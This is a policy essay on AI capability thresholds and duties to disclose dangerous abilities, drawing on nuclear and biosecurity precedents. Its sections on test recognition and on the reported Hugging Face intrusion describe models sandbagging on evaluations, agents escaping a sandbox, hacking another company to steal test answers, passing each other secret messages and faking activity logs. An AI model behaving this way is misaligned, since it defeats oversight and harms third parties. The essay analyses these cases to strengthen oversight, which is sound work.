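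The laws mostly stay within that limit. They use compute to decide which developers must do further work, including setting capability thresholds. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers by what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. This seems a sensible arrangement, because a developer wrongly flagged by its compute use faces extra testing rather than a ban. The erosion still matters, because an efficient developer below the compute line need not do the testing at all.

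### What companies have promised

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's weapons threshold was "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats.

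| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model helps with | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm in set scenarios | A world without generative AI |
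| Microsoft, High | People with some scientific education, or experts | Known threats for the former, novel ones for the latter | None |

The four companies have similar concerns, but a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. "Significantly" and "meaningful" have no agreed quantitative definition. Google DeepMind's definition refers to additional expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold and harder to test.

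Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so a new model does not look safer as other AI models improve. Meta defined its thresholds by how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If "uniquely" means that no other available model could do the same, the second company to develop a dangerous capability would not cross the threshold, and each release would make the next one look safer. Meta may have intended only a comparison with tools other than AI. Nuclear inspectors do not have a shifting baseline, because 8 kg of plutonium is a significant quantity regardless of how much neighbouring states have.

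The duties differ by level as well as by company. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs protections that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A model is rated Critical for biological risk if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering of a dangerous agent without human intervention.

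OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities. Like the IAEA's definition, this standard depends on what cannot be ruled out, which is cautious because it treats doubt as a reason to act. But the IAEA applies one set of figures to every state it inspects, whereas each AI company writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise the wording, as all twelve frameworks allowed.

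In the OECD and Oxford survey, Schuett and colleagues found that experts disagreed most strongly with the idea that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify them (+1.56). Respondents also opposed having governments alone set thresholds, though less strongly (−0.42). The sample was not representative, and the questions may have encouraged respondents to assume that thresholds are a good idea.

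### Abilities that grow after release

A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it, whereas a kilogram of plutonium does not become more explosive in storage. Suppose a model can find a flaw in a program but usually fails to turn it into a working attack. A customer then connects it to software that runs each attempt, returns the error message and lets the model try again a thousand times. The combined system may now exceed the capability threshold, even though the model's weights and training compute have not changed.

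Developers can anticipate some of this by testing a model with the best tools available, a practice known as capability elicitation. Only seven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed committed to it. Nine specified when or how often the company would test, and such commitments typically cover testing both before and after release. The IAEA's conversion times suggest that the interval between tests would be better based on how quickly the ability could become dangerous. A company might also set the threshold below the level that worries it, to leave room for improvements it did not foresee.

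The American biology policies provide a precedent for handling work that crosses a threshold after it has begun. Under the 2026 rules, researchers must keep reassessing their work. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI company could do something similar with a model on its own servers by withdrawing a tool or restricting access. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, so the test before release has to allow for everything users might later add.

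### Models that recognise a test

Nuclear inspectors have to account for deception by states, which can falsify records, borrow material from another site for the duration of an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. But the deception always comes from people, and the plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected. An AI model may itself behave differently when it is being tested.

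Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having a second model read its actions and written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports, based on its pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. This probably also makes it harder for testers to notice when a model has recognised a test. Anthropic has found that its models do recognise tests in some scenarios and change their behaviour. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse, on tests of dangerous abilities. A model might do this on human instructions or on its own, for instance to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests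 more often than researchers can detect.

High scores remain good evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, provided it did not simply find the answers. Low scores, which companies rely on to rule out dangerous abilities, are weaker evidence that a model lacks them, because a model that fails may not have tried.

More realistic tests help, and Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it does not consider this sufficient. If a threshold depends on what a developer can rule out, and developers can rule out less and less through testing, then more models should count as having crossed it. Otherwise, developers would be accepting weaker evidence without changing the threshold's wording.

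### Uplift by degrees

Biological "uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon. No natural point separates harmless models from dangerous ones, so it is hard to say which side of a threshold a model falls on. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI described its deep research system, before protections were added, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

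In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task without AI and 8% complete it with AI. Whether that increase is "meaningful" depends partly on values, since even a small increase might matter if the worst outcome is a pandemic. It would also be hard to detect. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the trial could not distinguish a real 3-point effect from chance. Even a rise from 5% to 15% would be borderline. A company could therefore run a careful trial and find no significant effect even though its model makes an attack more likely.

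Several levels make a mistake at any one of them less serious. Microsoft used four, from low to critical, and the experts in the survey generally preferred multiple tiers for capabilities. A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached the next level could add some monitoring or restrict some users, instead of choosing between a full release and no release.

A threshold can work even when the capability it limits increases gradually. Uranium enrichment is a continuous scale, and the 20% line has worked because inspectors in different countries can measure the same sample and get the same answer. No comparable measurement exists yet for biological uplift. Until one does, a shared threshold will depend on a shared test, with the same tasks, baseline and rule for doubtful results, even if the level chosen is somewhat arbitrary.

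## The duty to disclose: what, when and to whom

A shared test can establish that a model has crossed a threshold, but defenders can't benefit from the result until the developer tells someone. Debates about AI often conflate three duties to disclose. A developer may have to declare an activity, such as training a very large model, even if nobody has found a problem. It may also have to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or that an accident has happened, such as a model breaking into another company's computers.

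These duties give governments different amounts of warning. Declarations come earliest but are the least informative, since most declared activities turn out to be harmless. Accident reports are much more informative, but by then somebody may already have been hurt. Threshold disclosure comes in between, and it is probably the hardest to write into law, because the developer has to judge how dangerous its own product is.

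### Laboratories, reactors and outbreaks

The BWC relies on declarations by its members, who agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year about their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefence programmes and vaccine factories. In recent years only about half of the members have sent in their declarations, and the rest face no penalty. A missing declaration is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many governments have little to declare and few officials to do the paperwork. But this also means that a state with something to hide can skip its declaration without standing out.

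The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union announced only on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. When an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another country, the state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Radiation detectors in neighbouring countries help to enforce the convention, because they will probably reveal an accident that a government tries to conceal. An AI developer that conceals an incident runs a similar risk of exposure only if its model attacks someone who detects the attack.

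The IHR's test is the most useful of the three for AI, because officials can apply it before the facts are clear. Annex 2 of the regulations has a government ask four questions about a health event:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

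A state that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. States must report every case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, so the test combines a list of diseases with a judgement about consequences.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the states that accepted them, which do not include the United States. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the new wording, under which a state that lacks the information to answer the four questions "should", rather than "may", keep the WHO advised and consult it in good time. If a state refuses the WHO's offer of help, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the size of the risk justifies it. Otherwise, it generally does not share a notification with other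 states until it has declared an international emergency. A government can therefore report early without immediately alarming other countries, but it cannot count on confidentiality if it then refuses to cooperate.

The IHR's record shows why states still hold back from reporting. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by China. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. The 24-hour reporting deadline also starts only after a government has assessed the event, so a reluctant government can delay the assessment. An AI company has similar reasons to delay, since a report might frighten customers, inform competitors or lead to an order to stop work.

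### From finder to defender

The most detailed plan for threshold disclosure in AI comes from O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, who interviewed 66 experts in government, industry and research. They adapted a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that engineers can repair it before criminals hear of it. Their version has three roles:

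1. A finder discovers a dangerous ability. This is usually the developer, but it may be a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. A coordinator, preferably a government office, receives the finder's evidence, decides how serious it is and passes it to the right people.
3. Defenders act on it. They include government agencies, the developer itself and private bodies such as cloud providers and DNA synthesis companies.

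The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers both know about the ability and can get hold of a model that has it.

In the plan's cyber example, a company finds partway through a training run that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that protects civilian networks. CISA repeats the tests and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find weaknesses across several industries, and the owners of the affected systems repair them. A year later a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

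The example is plausible, but it depends on defenders having that full year. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, so defenders might get only three months. The example also depends on the company reporting in the middle of training, when it has the most to lose from a delay and the fewest outsiders could find out if it stayed silent.

O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps between this plan and the system in place in 2024. By late 2026, governments had narrowed some of them, but one had partly widened.

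The evaluation gap was a lack of reliable tests and of agreement about which abilities are dangerous. Governments have made real progress on cybersecurity tests, notably at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in poor shape. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

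When the plan appeared, companies, researchers and employees had reasons not to report dangerous abilities. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A researcher might break the law just by getting a model to produce nuclear secrets. Employees had no specific protection for speaking up, and nobody had set up an office to take voluntary reports. California has since created such an office and protected some employees. In 2024 a federal order also required companies to report certain test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes. Companies therefore have less of a federal duty to report dangerous abilities than they did when the plan appeared.

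The coordination gap was that no federal office was equipped to receive and distribute reports. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury and security agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse covers the later part of the cyber example but not reports about what a model can do, and it has no biological equivalent.

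No agency was clearly responsible for the risks specific to AI, such as deception or a model acting on its own. This defence gap remains largely open, and it became a real problem in July 2026.

### Duties at the end of 2026

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice of a large model | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or foreseen | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
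| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Serious harm; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| California SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
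| California SB 53, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents (from January 2027) | The same definition of an incident as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
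| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified benchmark of cyber ability | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal government | None |

The New York deadline and penalties come from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025. The California ones come from the enacted text in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, a database of AI laws.

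None of these instruments requires a developer to tell a government promptly that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The EU's two-week notice is based on compute, so it works more like a declaration. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, but only by the time they put it on the market. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. For models used only inside the company, the state gets the quarterly summaries. If a model crosses a threshold the day after a company sends one, the state may not find out for three months, which could be the entire adaptation buffer.

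The American executive order comes closest to threshold disclosure, since it concerns what a model can do. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners who get early access. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

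Participation may be less voluntary than it looks. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were designing the scheme. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline. Ropes & Gray expect that once most of the industry has joined such schemes, they tend to become the standard of care by which others judge a company.

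A developer also cannot look up where the threshold lies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but the White House still had not released it a month later. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies. De Mooy would publish a rough screen and keep the tests secret, citing encryption export controls, which used public key lengths while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. In reply, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is little to hide yet because the science is immature, and that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which it would want to keep private anyway. This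 is a fair defence of keeping the tests secret, but it does little to justify a secret threshold, because a company that does not know its model is dangerous won't volunteer it.

In September 2026 the White House added a second voluntary measure, an accord that Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers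 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord could help a company learn more about its own models, which it must do before it can inform anyone else. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) adds that the accord does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

### The attack on Hugging Face

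On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, running on two models, one of them unreleased, during an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Without any human telling them to, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

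The Californian broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own testing. After the Chernobyl accident, too, people outside the Soviet Union raised the alarm before the Soviet government did, but in this case even the operator, OpenAI, seems not to have known that it was the source.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more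 than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had just used every means available. Later evidence suggests deception. The evaluator METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet, since the attack injured nobody and did limited damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites reporting by Politico that the incident fell outside California's rules.

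A comparison with the IHR suggests what went wrong in the drafting. The Californian category requires several doubtful conditions to hold at once, whereas Annex 2 requires any two out of four. Suppose that each condition has a 60% chance of being met and that the chances are independent. Then:

- the chance that all three of three conditions hold is 0.6³ ≈ 22%
- the chance that at least two of four hold is 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 82%

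The numbers are invented, and real conditions are not independent, but the difference is large. The criteria in an Annex 2 for AI might be whether an event was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether it affected systems outside the company, and whether other developers' models could do the same. The attack on Hugging Face would have met at least two of them. This test would also produce more false alarms, but that is tolerable if the first report is short.

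Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk until they have investigated it, so a law that makes these findings a condition of reporting puts the steps in the wrong order. They would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change what the government and the public believe about the risks. This is the right aim, but a company's lawyers would find that standard vaguer than a set of four questions.

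California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on its AI law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

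The complaint's most revealing allegation for disclosure is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The figure counts losses of control, not cyberattacks, and many may have been trivial. Still, an early-warning system needs to collect near misses, and these came to light in connection with an investigation after the accident.

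### When the duty should begin

A duty tied to release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because one of the models had not been released and the harm occurred during testing. It would also miss any model that is never released. The American order has this weakness because its 30-day period counts back from a planned release to trusted partners. The period never starts for a company that keeps a model to itself, although the company may still ask the government to assess the model.

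The start of training is the earliest practical point for disclosure. By then a company knows how much compute it will use, but not what the model will be able to do, so it can offer only a declaration. This helps a government decide which companies to watch, but it doesn't give a hospital's software supplier a reason to start looking for flaws.

The best time to disclose seems to be when a test, during or after training, first leaves the developer unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has shown that a company can report at this stage. Its August 2026 announcement about critical cyber abilities concerned Astra, an unreleased model, and it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement was voluntary. Under the rules in the table, another company could probably have stayed silent until its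 next quarterly summary was due without breaking any of them.

The main objection to an early duty to disclose is that it discourages testing, because a company can avoid reporting bad results by testing less. Arnold and Llerena would answer this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that skipping a test is itself a violation, and by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also mention METR's argument for periodic reports, which don't give a company a reason to rush its assessment just before a release.

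Another objection, raised by O'Brien and colleagues, is that companies unsure of their obligations will report everything, as has happened with the American hotline for child abuse images, and swamp the people who have to read the reports. A two-stage duty would help with both problems. The developer would send a notice of a few lines within a day or so, and a full report once it understood what had happened. Developers could cover routine results in regular summaries and send the fast notice only when a model crosses a threshold or gets out of its test environment, even if the escape does no damage.

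### Who should receive the report

Proposals for who should receive disclosures differ mainly in who funds the body and who can see its files. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours a standards body funded by the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours an agency created by statute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Fusco wants a regulator that receives reports in confidence. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum of developers and outside security experts.

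O'Brien and colleagues say a coordinator needs technical expertise, impartiality, and the trust of both companies and defenders. Each proposal does well on some of these qualities at the expense of others.

An industry-funded body can pay the salaries that AI researchers command, which is a serious advantage over a centre with $10 million a year, but its weakness is a lack of independence. American utilities set up a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect power stations and keep their findings confidential, and it has a good reputation. But it has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. No agency has comparable powers over American AI developers, so this precedent suggests that Hassabis's body would work best as a supplement to something like Amodei's agency.

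A statute gives an agency powers and stops companies from choosing who receives their disclosures, but it does not guarantee the agency expertise or independence from politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American testing centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Congress could protect an agency better by giving it its own budget and its director a fixed term, but only if Congress kept funding it.

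The NSA has the expertise and is used to keeping secrets, but it both writes the benchmark and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they take no money from the developers, and having a civilian agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would improve decisions, but the NSA would still have a conflict of interest because it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign networks. It could use a report that a model finds unknown software flaws for attack as well as defence. This gives foreign developers a reason not to take part, and Ropes & Gray warn that the arrangement may drive American and foreign AI industries apart.

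Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the recipient acts on the reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes this, and the state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Months later some state lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following the law. A confidential regulator of the kind Fusco proposes would always have this problem. SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report with anonymised totals from January 2027.

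A multi-stakeholder body is the most credible place to set thresholds, because no single interest controls it. But it is a poor place to send an urgent report about a dangerous ability, since its members would include competitors and each extra member could leak the report. A government office with legal duties of confidentiality could receive the reports instead, while the multi-stakeholder body wrote the thresholds and later reviewed how well officials had handled the reports.

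The IHR and the 1986 nuclear convention exist so that neighbours learn of a danger in time to protect themselves, yet none of the AI duties in the table requires anyone to warn another state outside the EU. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government, and Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act permits sharing with foreign authorities under confidentiality agreements, but neither provision requires it. If an American company discovers that its model can break into a widely used hospital system, hospitals in Kenya and Brazil depend on someone in Washington choosing to warn them.

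### Protecting the people who report

Duties on companies depend on employees noticing problems and being willing to raise them. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

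A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the limits of this protection. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged remaining staff from disagreeing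 openly.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, since details of how a model escaped a sandbox could help someone reproduce the escape, and even a well-intentioned employee can disclose something unsafe. But people outside OpenAI know how the agents cooperated in large part because of METR's investigation. If staff can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator, they will probably tell evaluators less.

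SB 53 might not help in such a case, because outside evaluators are not among the recipients it lists. An employee who takes a concern to METR rather than to the attorney general may have to rely on more general employment law. The act also protects only employees, although contracted evaluators are among the people most likely to find a dangerous ability. Legislators could extend the protection to contractors, and to disclosures made to evaluators the company has engaged, on condition that the evaluators keep technical details confidential. Companies would lose little by this, since they already trust those evaluators with their models.

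## When disclosure itself spreads the danger

Evaluators and regulators have to keep some details confidential because a true report can help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea from which a capable developer can work out the rest. Pointing out which published facts are useful can also increase the danger, because it saves an attacker from searching through many possibilities.

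This creates a dilemma for threshold disclosure. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into a common system for storing patient records. Hospitals can start looking for the flaw, but so can criminals, who now know which of thousands of systems to search. Rival developers also learn that the ability is within reach. If the developer stays silent, the hospitals get no warning.

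### Szilárd and the fission papers

The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on private papers and interviews, reports that leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought that the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilárd then had in mind.

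The discovery of uranium fission, which became public in January 1939, made a chain reaction a realistic possibility, provided each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about this, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that Fermi called the possibility remote, meaning about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Both Fermi and Szilárd wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, and Szilárd thought it meant preparing for it.

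In March Szilárd and his allies got the Columbia University group, including a reluctant Fermi, to delay publishing its papers. They proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships do the same. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed.

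Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris rejected Szilárd's proposal to withhold fission research from publication. The group had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, and on 22 April it published an estimate of how many. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His group also thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and it needed to publish first to raise money to develop nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from a couple of refugees with no authority over anyone else. Fermi had written to Paris two days after Szilárd's first letter without mentioning secrecy, and a news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already made the group's discovery. The French also doubted that papers circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans.

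The April paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilárd withheld a paper on reactor design, and Fermi, at a senior colleague's request, withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper describing the route to plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists published a step on that route without seeing its significance. After protests, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a few people. Within weeks, without government involvement, it controlled what American scientists published on fission.

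The war explains much of the difference, because Germany was defeating France when Breit wrote to the editors. But Breit also wrote on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, whereas the French had heard only from individuals. AI developers, too, will probably find it easier to withhold a result if a recognised body asks all of them to.

### How much the secrecy achieved

The researcher Katja Grace examined whether Szilárd's efforts reduced the danger. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of that study, the secrecy probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone. It may have made little difference in the end, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

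The graphite measurement shows why it is hard to be more definite. German scientists wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and that the countries that most needed it seem not to have noticed. Fermi's name might have attracted more attention, but publication alone did not guarantee that a rival would use a result.

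Ord is more sceptical about secrecy than Grace, partly because trying to keep a secret can give it away. Soviet scientists inferred that America was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions and realised that the problem was important.

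One of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could be built. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on a weapon that might never work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima showed that it could. Spies supplied much of the detail. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. He concludes that AI developers cannot put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

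This is a good argument against relying on secrecy for long, but it doesn't rule out short delays. Even two extra months would matter when an adaptation buffer may last only three.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and a dispute over publication followed:

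1. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.
2. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted about a year.
3. In February experts at a WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.
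4. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.
5. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed the methods to check the results and develop vaccines. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference, so it was no longer fully secret. Opponents feared that the papers would serve as instructions for starting a pandemic. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that many scholars also questioned whether the work was as essential to public health as the researchers maintained.

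Redaction made sense only if vaccine researchers and health officials could still get the missing details, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Export controls and freedom of information law made it hard to build one in a few weeks. The board's original recommendation might have been workable if one had already existed.

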